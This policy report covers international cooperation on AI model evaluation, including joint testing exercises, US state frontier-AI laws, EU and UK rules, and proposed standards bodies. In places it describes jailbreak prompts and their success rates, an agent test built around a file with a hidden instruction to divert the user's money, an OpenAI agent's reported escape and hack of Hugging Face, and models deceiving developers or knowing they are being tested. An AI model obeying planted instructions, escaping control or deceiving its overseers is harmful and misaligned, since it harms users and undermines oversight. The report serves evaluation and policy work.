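The main forum for this work is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India are not members.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the new name as reflecting the members' focus on the science of measurement. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the American and British institutes had done earlier that year.

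The group's focus changed a little along with its name. Two of the three exercises before the change tested whether models refused harmful requests or behaved safely, while the first guidance after it is mostly about measuring what models can do. That narrower purpose probably helps keep the group together, because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to measure a model's abilities.

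| Exercise | Models | Tests | Leading institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, and knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in 10 languages | Singapore, Japan, UK |
| July 2025, first part | Two unnamed models | Leaks of private information and fraud by AI agents, in 9 languages | Singapore |
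| July 2025, second part | Two other unnamed models | Hacking tasks | UK |

### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). This exercise gives the clearest evidence on whether competent teams reach the same score.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
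|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths), before debugging | 89.9% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 77.5% | 73.3% ± 0.4 | 82.7% ± 0.3 |

On the maths test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores still differed by more than five points. The teams then shared their code, read the transcripts together and found that the difference came from how their software picked the answer out of the model's text and from the limit on how much the model could write. If the limit cuts a model off just before its final answer, for example, the software marks good reasoning as wrong.

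Debugging removed most of the gap between the British and American scores. They still differ by 1.6 points, about two standard errors for a test of GSM8K's size (1,319 questions), so chance may not explain all of the difference. For most purposes, a government could treat the scores as the same.

On the reading test, the two teams' results differed, although neither team made a mistake. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and scored it at 73.3% ± 0.4. The American team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. Its score of 82.7% therefore came closer to measuring what the model could do with help. The published margins of error are far too small to cover the 9.4-point difference, because they account for the chance selection of questions but not for the choices a team makes. A regulator who saw only the British result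 could not have known from it that another good team might report a score that much higher.

Two competent teams can therefore reach nearly the same score, but only if they agree on the instructions, limits and scoring as well as the benchmark. They probably also have to inspect each other's code. These were easy cases, too. The institutes acknowledged that the maths and reading tests were likely saturated, meaning the best models already scored too high for the tests to separate them.

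### Judging harm in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, for which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some asked for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or copyright violations, and others tried to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes more judgement than marking a maths answer. People who knew each language decided whether the answers were acceptable, and a third model judged the same answers automatically.

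On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards generally worked slightly better in English than in other languages, though the gap was sometimes large. Tricks to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

The automated judge missed many harmful answers. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, it approved 40 of the 81 that people found unacceptable. It raised no false alarms in that set, so testers could use it for a first screening, but they could not rely on its approval.

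Human annotators also disagreed. The French and English annotators read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought they were detailed enough to help an offender. The Canadian team pointed out that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for piracy under Canadian law, because the copyright there had expired in 2016. Training annotators better would not remove that difference, since the correct label depends on the country. However, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages arose because the model had answered differently, not because annotators had judged its answers differently.

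### Testing agents

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the third exercise, on AI agents. In the first part, agents used simulated tools to carry out 156 tasks in each language. In one kind of task, the agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. The two models passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks.

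These figures do not clearly measure safety, because an agent could fail by carrying out a harmful instruction, refusing a harmless one or being unable to use its tools. The Canadian testers found that agents sometimes did less harm in Farsi because they could not operate the translated tools, and expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Judging was also harder, with the two automated judges disagreeing with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

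In the second part, British, Australian and EU testers gave two open models 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and varied one setting at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office ran some of these tests. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes.

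The testers also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open ("encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py"), which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The testers searched the transcripts and found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Some of these tasks were still solvable, but a government that looked only at the final scores could have underestimated the models.

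The write-up is inconsistent about the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In the detailed analysis, a higher temperature hurt Model E and barely affected Model F. The list of key findings and UK AISI's summary reverse the two models. Somebody probably swapped the labels, but an evaluator who relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

### What the members agree on

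UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement that the Network published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, set up the model to suit that purpose, and check the quality of the results. They should report each evaluation separately, with estimates of uncertainty and enough detail about the methods for others to repeat it, and explain the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

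The first exercise shows why this was worth writing down, even though few evaluators would object to any of it. Three national institutes gave the same model the same test, got different scores, and needed each other's code to find out why.

The members left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to prioritise when money is short, which details to keep secret, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it. Three institutes have since proposed answers. According to AISI, France's institute, for example, recommends first asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision.

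*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance that the Network (now abbreviated NAAIMES) completed in July, covers method in more detail. Under the guidance, evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but they may give models different prompts to find the best each model can do, provided that they record what they changed. Both reading-test scores from 2024 could stand under this rule because they measured different things.

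The guidance also advises evaluators to:

- check automated judges against human judgements on a sample of answers;
- keep full logs and record the exact model version and settings;
- look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online;
- report any signs that a model knew it was being tested.

The guidance covers only existing tests that software can score. It does not cover how to interpret the results, attacks on safeguards, most of the special problems of testing agents, studies of how much a model helps a person, or tests of what a model tends to do. These exclusions include much of what governments most want to know about frontier models. For example, an evaluator could follow the guidance perfectly and still not know whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. The members plan to work on agents next.

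### How certain is a score of 80%?

Under the guidance, evaluators should report uncertainty and keep the questions they use to adjust a test separate from those they use for the final score. For example, an evaluator with a benchmark of 200 questions might use 3 to explore the model's behaviour, 147 to improve her prompts and 50 for the final test. If the model answers 40 of those 50 correctly, it scores 80%.

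If the questions are a random sample of the subject, the standard error is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so it runs from roughly 69% to 91%. If another model scores 88% on a test of the same size, the evaluator can't confidently say it is better. She would need nearly 700 questions in the final test to narrow the interval to three points either side of 80%.

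Running the same 50 questions many times would help only a little, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers but adds no new questions. In the joint hacking tests, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Scoring the model on all 200 questions, instead of only those saved for the end, would halve the margin of error. But it would probably also inflate the score, because the evaluator chose her prompts for how well they worked on 147 of those questions. An unbiased score with a wide margin is more useful to a regulator than an inflated one with a narrow margin. The guidance suggests saving 20–30% of the questions for the final test as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions can be more flexible.

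### Agreements between two countries

The US and the UK were working together before the Network existed. On 1 April 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding between their institutes. It called for a common approach to testing, at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model, and possible staff exchanges.

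The two institutes soon began testing models before release, starting with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They published their findings in November and December 2024. Each institute mostly ran its own tests and shared the results. This covered more risks than running the same tests twice, but gave less evidence about whether the two would have reached the same score. In the American institute's test of 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model solved 35%, a difference of four challenges that could easily be due to chance.

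The partnership continued after the change of government in Washington. In 2026 the two institutes published a joint paper on analysing the logs of AI tests, which the Network's guidance cites. Both also helped test Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release that June. In September, despite the memorandum, the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers had finished.

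Britain and Canada renewed a similar agreement on 13 October 2026, two days after the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work, which build on a partnership from May 2024.

| Area | What the two governments plan |
|---|---|
| Standards | Develop compatible security standards and choose priorities for international ones |
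| Information | Share more about AI security, using Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports |
| Technical work | Hold regular exchanges on models and testing methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations |

The secure channels may be the most useful part, because the Network's published work can't include classified findings or dangerous test questions. Most of the Network's members are outside Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The two governments promise only to "explore" coordinated evaluations. They want common standards to help people recognise good security practices, but they do not promise to accept each other's test results.

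### From a shared method to a standard

The Network's guidance shows how the early stages can work. CAISI drafted American guidance on automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, and released it for comment shortly before the Network's members published their areas of agreement in February 2026. By July, the ten members had completed guidance that drew heavily on the American draft.

Before such a text became an ISO/IEC standard, other laboratories would need to try the method and reproduce one another's results. A national standards body, such as ANSI or BSI, could then propose it to SC 42. Standards usually take about three years, so a proposal made in July 2026 would become a standard in mid-2029. No Network method appears to have completed this process by December 2026. The closest project is Singapore's proposed ISO/IEC standard on benchmarking and red-teaming. Singapore helped to lead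 all three joint exercises and ran many of the tests on its own software, Moonshot, so its experience may well influence the draft. However, the Network's other members have not agreed to support the proposal.

Regulators could use the guidance sooner. As NAAIMES notes, the EU's Code of Practice requires tests of the most capable models to be valid and reproducible. A developer could cite the guidance to show that its tests meet this requirement, and the AI Office would find it awkward to reject a method that the EU had helped to agree on. Following the guidance would not give the developer a presumption of conformity, however, and would help only with the kinds of test the guidance covers.

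The reporting rules are probably the best candidates for a formal standard. A list of what evaluators must disclose would have shown why the scores differed in 2024. The members would first have to agree on how flexible a report template should be.

### Political backing and access to models

The Network has no power over developers and depends on governments whose interest may fade. The United States helped to lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the second or third, although the hacking tests used American code. The Network loses much of its value for testing frontier AI if the United States, where most leading developers are based, takes little part.

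The United States stayed in the Network, however. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network. NIST also says that CAISI takes part to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" and will keep arguing for American interests. Washington thus supports common measurement on American terms, but this does not commit it to share models or to act on a joint result.

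The objection about access is stronger. Every model the Network named in its exercises had publicly available weights, and none of its three reports describes a test of an unreleased model. This limit is reasonable because developers negotiate access with individual governments, and sharing unprotected copies with all ten members would increase the risk of theft.

Testers can still learn a lot about a method from an older model, but some lessons may not carry over to stronger models. The agents in the third exercise showed almost no improvement from processing more than a million tokens. UK AISI has since found that newer agents can solve harder tasks when given more compute. Seah and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for more capable models.

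Access is also uneven within the Network. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared the members' roles in all three exercises and found that the leading institutes also ran the models, with no record of Kenya or Canada running any. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya was the member best placed to notice their errors in Kiswahili.

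The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models. Canada's role suggests that national wealth is not the only explanation. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of an exercise. This would take fairly few resources for open models and would provide more independent scores to compare.

Developers may become more willing to let outsiders test their models. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that by September 2026 key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Joint testing would benefit most if a developer let two institutes run the same test on the same unreleased model and publish both scores.

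## Where the three approaches fit together and where they conflict

A joint test can give several governments the same evidence, but each then applies its own rules to it. Those rules can relate to one another in four ways, and words such as "alignment" and "harmonisation" tend to obscure which one is meant.

### Identical, interoperable, equivalent or recognised

The US, the EU and the UK have no AI rules with identical text and limits. Within the EU, the AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, so they share the same rules.

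Rules are interoperable if they differ but a company can use the same terms, tests or records to comply with each. If Britain allowed hiring software an error rate of 5% and the EU allowed 3%, a vendor could measure the rate once and compare it with both limits.

An authority grants equivalence when it decides that another authority's rule achieves the same purpose as its own, so a company need only follow the other rule. For example, California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal rule or guidance document on AI incidents if its requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and it breaks California law if it fails to do so. The office must withdraw the designation if the two sets of requirements stop being equivalent.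 New York's law has a similar option. Both options cover only federal documents, so a report to the EU's AI Office cannot replace one required by either state.

Under mutual recognition, two countries can keep different rules, but each accepts tests or certificates issued in the other. The EU and the US have had such an agreement since 1998, according to *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* by ECIPE, a trade policy think tank. ECIPE lists telecommunications equipment, medicines and medical devices among the products the agreement covers. For example, an approved American laboratory can test a router against the EU's rules and issue a certificate that is valid in Europe. For medicines, the two sides accept each other's factory inspections. Building the necessary trust was slow, and the American regulator did not accept inspectors from the last remaining EU member state until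 July 2019.

Under Article 39 of the AI Act, foreign assessment bodies can do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the same or equivalent requirements. Recital 127 adds that the Commission should actively pursue such agreements (European Commission, *Article 39*; *Recital 127*). As of December 2026, no such agreement appears to cover AI.

An agreement to recognise outside certificates would help an American laboratory that wanted to assess face-recognition software or AI in medical devices for the European market. It would make little difference for frontier models or hiring tools, which have no such certificates, because the AI Office evaluates the models itself and vendors assess their own hiring tools.

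### State laws in place of a federal one

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so the binding American safety rules come from the states. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer state bills that CSIS compared includes that requirement.

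SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also lists a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

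California has no routine way to check whether companies comply with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies choose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. But the law can produce that evidence only if it makes companies report the right events.

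*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the escape of the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face. Under the law, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI originally opposed the law but in August asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

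New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it borrows much of the language of California's SB 53 and uses the same thresholds. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and a new state office can add reporting requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, legislators cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

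In 2026, Illinois adopted the independent check that California and New York had dropped from their bills. From January 2028, large developers there must pay for an annual audit of whether they comply with the law. According to the law firm Clark Hill, the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report.

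Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "a de facto national compliance standard". That is plausible, because developers are unlikely to build a separate model for each state. But the laws standardise what companies must document, and each company still chooses how much risk to accept. The arrangement could also be short-lived, because an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House wants Congress to override them.

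### One frontier model in three markets

Cedar, the hypothetical model used earlier to compare compute thresholds, took 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Suppose its American developer has annual revenue of $2 billion, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and releases Cedar in all three markets on 15 December 2026.

The US federal government does not require the developer to have Cedar tested, though the developer may offer it early access. In California, the developer must publish its framework and transparency report. New York's duties begin 17 days after the release. In the EU, the developer must send the AI Office a safety report and meet the AI Act's other duties for models with systemic risk. In Britain, it can choose whether to let UK AISI test Cedar.

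The developer can reuse much of its evidence. Suppose it has tested whether Cedar helps novices with a dangerous laboratory task and paid an outside evaluator to check the result. It can summarise the test in a system card, the document that developers commonly publish with a new model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) confirms that California accepts a transparency report as part of a system card, as New York will. The developer can send the full results to the AI Office, and CAISI and UK AISI can use them to decide what to test themselves.

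Some of the work developers do to comply with EU rules does not help them comply with California's. The Code requires an assessment of harmful manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include. That definition covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the EU's copyright and training-data duties.

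If the developer skipped a safety test that it had promised in its own framework, California could seek up to $1 million. The EU could fine it up to $60 million (3% of its turnover), and the AI Office could restrict the model. Britain could not penalize it.

Suppose that in January Cedar breaks into another company's network and causes $5 million in damage, but nobody is hurt. Neither California nor New York requires a report unless the model also deceived its developer in the way described above. The EU's Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the break-in had injured someone, the developer would have had 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. New York's period starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and California's starts when the developer discovers the incident.

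These differences cost the developer money, but it can usually comply with every rule by following the most demanding one. The rules strictly conflict only when one government requires what another forbids. The American hold on Anthropic's models in June came close to creating such a conflict. If the Commerce Department again barred foreign nationals from using a model already on sale in Europe, and the AI Office ordered the developer to let the Office's staff evaluate that model, the developer would need an American licence to comply, even under a common testing standard.

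### One hiring tool in three markets

In December 2026, older discrimination and privacy laws matter more than AI laws to a company that sells software for ranking job applicants in New York City, Lyon and Leeds.

American federal law bans employment discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, disability and age (for people 40 and over), and rejected applicants can sue. New York City also bars employers from using software to select candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor compares groups by sex and race, dividing each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The city does not set a minimum ratio. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

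Data protection and equality law already apply in Lyon, as does the AI Act's ban on software that infers workers' emotions, which has narrow exceptions. The strict duties for hiring software start in December 2027. The vendor will then have to assess the software before selling it and register it in an EU database. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, explains that a public authority using the software will also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

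In Leeds, the employer must comply with the Equality Act, and both the employer and the vendor may have duties under data protection law. Nobody has to approve the tool before it is sold.

The vendor can reuse its testing method, code, documentation and records of software changes in both New York and Lyon. Reusing the test results is harder, because the vendor needs different data and different groups in each city. A New York audit covers American racial categories and does not have to cover age. An employer in Lyon will often have no record of applicants' ethnicity, because European data law restricts its collection.

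### The two cases side by side

| Product and place | Main duties | Who checks | When | Maximum penalty | Reusable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, US federal | None; testing is voluntary | CAISI or other agencies, if the developer agrees | Before or after release | None for declining | Test results and logs |
| Frontier model, California | Publish a framework and report; report incidents | Attorney general, if there is a suspected breach | Documents before release, enforcement after | $1 million per violation | System card |
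| Frontier model, New York from January 2027 | Similar, with faster incident reports | New state office and attorney general | Documents before release, enforcement after | $1 million, then $3 million | System card |
| Frontier model, EU | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report to the AI Office | AI Office | Report normally due by release, most checks after | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Full test results, outside evaluations |
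| Frontier model, UK | None; testing is voluntary | UK AISI, if the developer agrees | Usually before release | None for declining | Test results and logs |
| Hiring tool, US | Avoid unlawful discrimination; annual audit in New York City | Courts and agencies; private auditor in New York City | Mostly after sale; audit before use | Damages; city fines of up to $1,500 per violation | Test method, records |
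| Hiring tool, EU now | Follow data protection and equality law | Data protection authorities and courts | Mostly after sale | 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, for data breaches of the law | Test method, records |
| Hiring tool, EU from December 2027 | Also manage risks, document and register the tool | The vendor, then regulators | Before and after sale | 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act; the lower figure for small firms | Test method, technical documentation |
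| Hiring tool, UK | Follow data protection and equality law | Information Commissioner and tribunals | Mostly after sale | 4% of turnover or £17.5 million, whichever is higher, under data law; uncapped compensation for discrimination | Test method, records |

Joint government testing could reduce duplicated work on the frontier model. It would not do the same for the hiring tool, because none of the three governments tests such software before it is sold. The tool's vendor would gain more from a common method for calculating error rates and a common format for reporting them.

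### Tables that map one framework to another

Crosswalks, the matching tables introduced earlier, are the easiest way for a company to find evidence it can reuse. NIST said in a 2023 introduction to its crosswalks that alignment with international standards was a top priority for its AI framework. One table, which Microsoft supplied, matches that framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001.

The hiring vendor can use the table to look up the framework's item on fairness, Measure 2.11, under which an organisation evaluates bias and documents the results. NIST's copy of the table matches this item to clause B.5.5, on assessing an AI system's effects on society. The two items are related, but satisfying one does not necessarily satisfy the other. If the vendor has records for B.5.5, it can start with those, but they might discuss fairness in recruitment only generally and contain no error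 rates for any group.

The table also needs checking. It labels clause B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another.

The link with the EU is much weaker. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists one table that includes the AI Act. The table dates from January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and relates that proposal to the framework's general characteristics of trustworthy AI. It predates the final duties for general-purpose models and the 2026 amendments. NIST states that listing a crosswalk does not imply that either document fully covers the other.

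Keeping these tables up to date is useful work. In August 2025, for instance, an American standards committee revised the table for ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management. Japan compared terminology first and then concepts in its comparison with NIST's framework, which makes it easier to spot where the two use the same word for different ideas. Even an accurate crosswalk has no legal force. A regulator would have to formally decide that two documents are equivalent before a company could rely on one to satisfy the other.

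### The Hiroshima reports

The Hiroshima AI Process is meant to make companies' safety practices comparable without changing any country's law. The G7 began it under Japan's presidency in 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 kinds of action, including reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping to develop standards. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, opened a system for companies to report how they apply the code.

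The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, with simpler forms, new material on AI agents, and separate questions for organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that use AI. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it.

By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, 16 of which had reported in both years, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD had published no report from Mistral, which had pledged to submit one, or from Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. French organisations submitted no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency. No organisation listed under the UK had reported, so the system is a poor guide to how British companies manage AI risks.

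Readers can use the HAIP reports to compare which risks companies say they look for, whether they use outside testers, who inside the company is responsible, and whether dangerous capabilities trigger extra safeguards. The reports are much less useful for comparing how well these measures work. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 24 reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused more on a particular model. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned.

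The wording of the questions was partly to blame, since many asked whether a company did something and a general "yes" was a natural answer. Version 2.0 should at least make it easier to compare model developers with one another rather than with other kinds of organisation, such as the consultancy and the school that have submitted reports.

The OECD doesn't check the reports. Its *G7 AI transparency reporting* records participants' objection that a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage participation. The objection has some merit, since a company that admits a weakness would look worse than one that hides it, but it is an argument against ranking unverified reports. If outside auditors confirmed key answers, an honest company would have less to fear from comparison. As a smaller step, Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose which parts of a report an auditor has reviewed,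 who the auditor was and what they found.

A Hiroshima report also has no legal effect in the two cases above. Under the OECD's disclaimer, participation does not count as compliance with, or equivalence to, another framework.

### Can common standards join different legal systems?

In its 2024 plan, NIST assumed that regulators who build on the same standards will end up with compatible rules. The two cases support this assumption for the evidence regulators use, but not for the decisions they base on it.

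Countries can agree on technical terms such as "model version" and "error rate" without adopting each other's policies. Legal terms are harder to share because they determine who must comply. California, for example, counts a model's escape as a critical safety incident only if it injures someone, so developers do not have to report escapes that injure no one.

Test methods are also good candidates for cooperation. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that G7 leaders agreed in June 2026 to share "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies". Bitter notes that the agreement came days after the American hold on Anthropic's models, while other members were trying to depend less on the United States.

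Incident reports could share a format even though the laws differ on which incidents count. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A common form could add the model version, the harm and the countries affected. The developer would fill it in once and send it wherever the law required, although New York might receive it first, with some answers missing.

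The three jurisdictions could accept the same measurements and still disagree about what risk is acceptable and whether an employer had broken the law. The software in the earlier example wrongly rejected 15% of qualified applicants over fifty and 2.5% of younger ones. It passed 85% of the older group and 97.5% of the younger group, a ratio of 87%. Under a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% suggests discrimination, so the software would pass that test. Yet it made the error six times as often for older people, and chance could hardly explain a gap that large in a sample of 1,000. An American court might consider this statistical evidence as well as the ratio. A British employer might have to show that using the software was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

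Fundamental rights differ for similar reasons. American federal law protects workers from age discrimination only if they are 40 or older, while British and EU law protect younger workers too. British and EU equality law use similar tests to decide when a disadvantage is justified because Britain wrote its law while it was an EU member. A technical standard would have been a poor substitute for that common legislation.

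Frameworks for frontier models have converged on some basic duties. CSIS found four in all nine state, European and voluntary frameworks it compared: write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. These duties largely match what leading companies already did, and they were not based on an ISO standard on dangerous capabilities. A future standard could still have some effect in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards but lets them choose how to do so.

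Each legal system also sets its own rules on liability, meaning who has to pay for harm. A new EU directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people injured by a defect claim compensation without proving negligence. In the United States, liability depends largely on state law, and New York's RAISE Act creates no right for victims to sue. If Cedar injured people in Lyon and New York in the same way, the developer could give both courts the same test report, but one victim might win compensation and the other might not.

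## Who should set global standards for frontier AI

No international standards body has set a limit on frontier models' capabilities. In 2026, four sets of candidates came forward to do so: the leading American developers, an American-led coalition of democracies, a wider group of states, and bodies open to every country.

| Proposal | Who would write the standards | Who would verify | After a breach | Main absentees | Status in December 2026 |
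|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Accredited auditors, perhaps the Authority too | Not settled | Governments, Meta, Chinese developers | Planned for launch by early 2027 |
| US-led coalition | The US and its allies, with companies | Not settled | Not settled | China, most developing countries | Proposal only |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | States, perhaps through a new institution | Qualified independent evaluators | Not stated | US, China, India, UK, France, Japan | Endorsed by 21 countries and the European Commission |
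| Paris Call | National authorities, with common technical standards | Independent evaluators, under those authorities | Left to national law | US, China, India, Google, Meta | Signed by nine states and nine companies |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | Independent checkers | Not stated | Countries outside the G20 | British proposal for 2027 |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nothing | Companies, as members | Both exist; the US opposed the panel |
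| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that join China's initiative | Not stated | Not stated | US | Promoted by China |

### The companies

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a detailed version of the companies' proposal in July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggests a US standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, American or foreign, would have to pass them before entering the US market. If the situation were serious enough, the body could also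 coordinate a slowdown among developers.

The argument for letting companies lead has four steps:

1. They have the engineers, computers and money that frontier testing needs.
2. A private body can replace an outdated test within months, while an ISO standard takes about three years.
3. Developers will accept common tests if their rivals have to take them too.
4. When the tests work, the government can make them compulsory.

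The first two steps are fairly secure. The British institute's Zero Energy test quickly became outdated, so quarterly updates of the kind Hassabis suggested look necessary. The third step is doubtful because some developers expect to lose from common tests. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

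The fourth step has already met resistance. The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). 李 attributed the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

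They now plan to start the Authority without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and accrediting auditors. In September the working group was still debating whether the Authority should test models itself, which CAISI already does. The first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, although the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

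A company that pays its own examiner has influence over the result. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. They propose that only money from outside the industry should pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies would pay for shared testing tools. This would answer much of the objection, but the three companies have little reason to give up control of the definitions unless a government insists.

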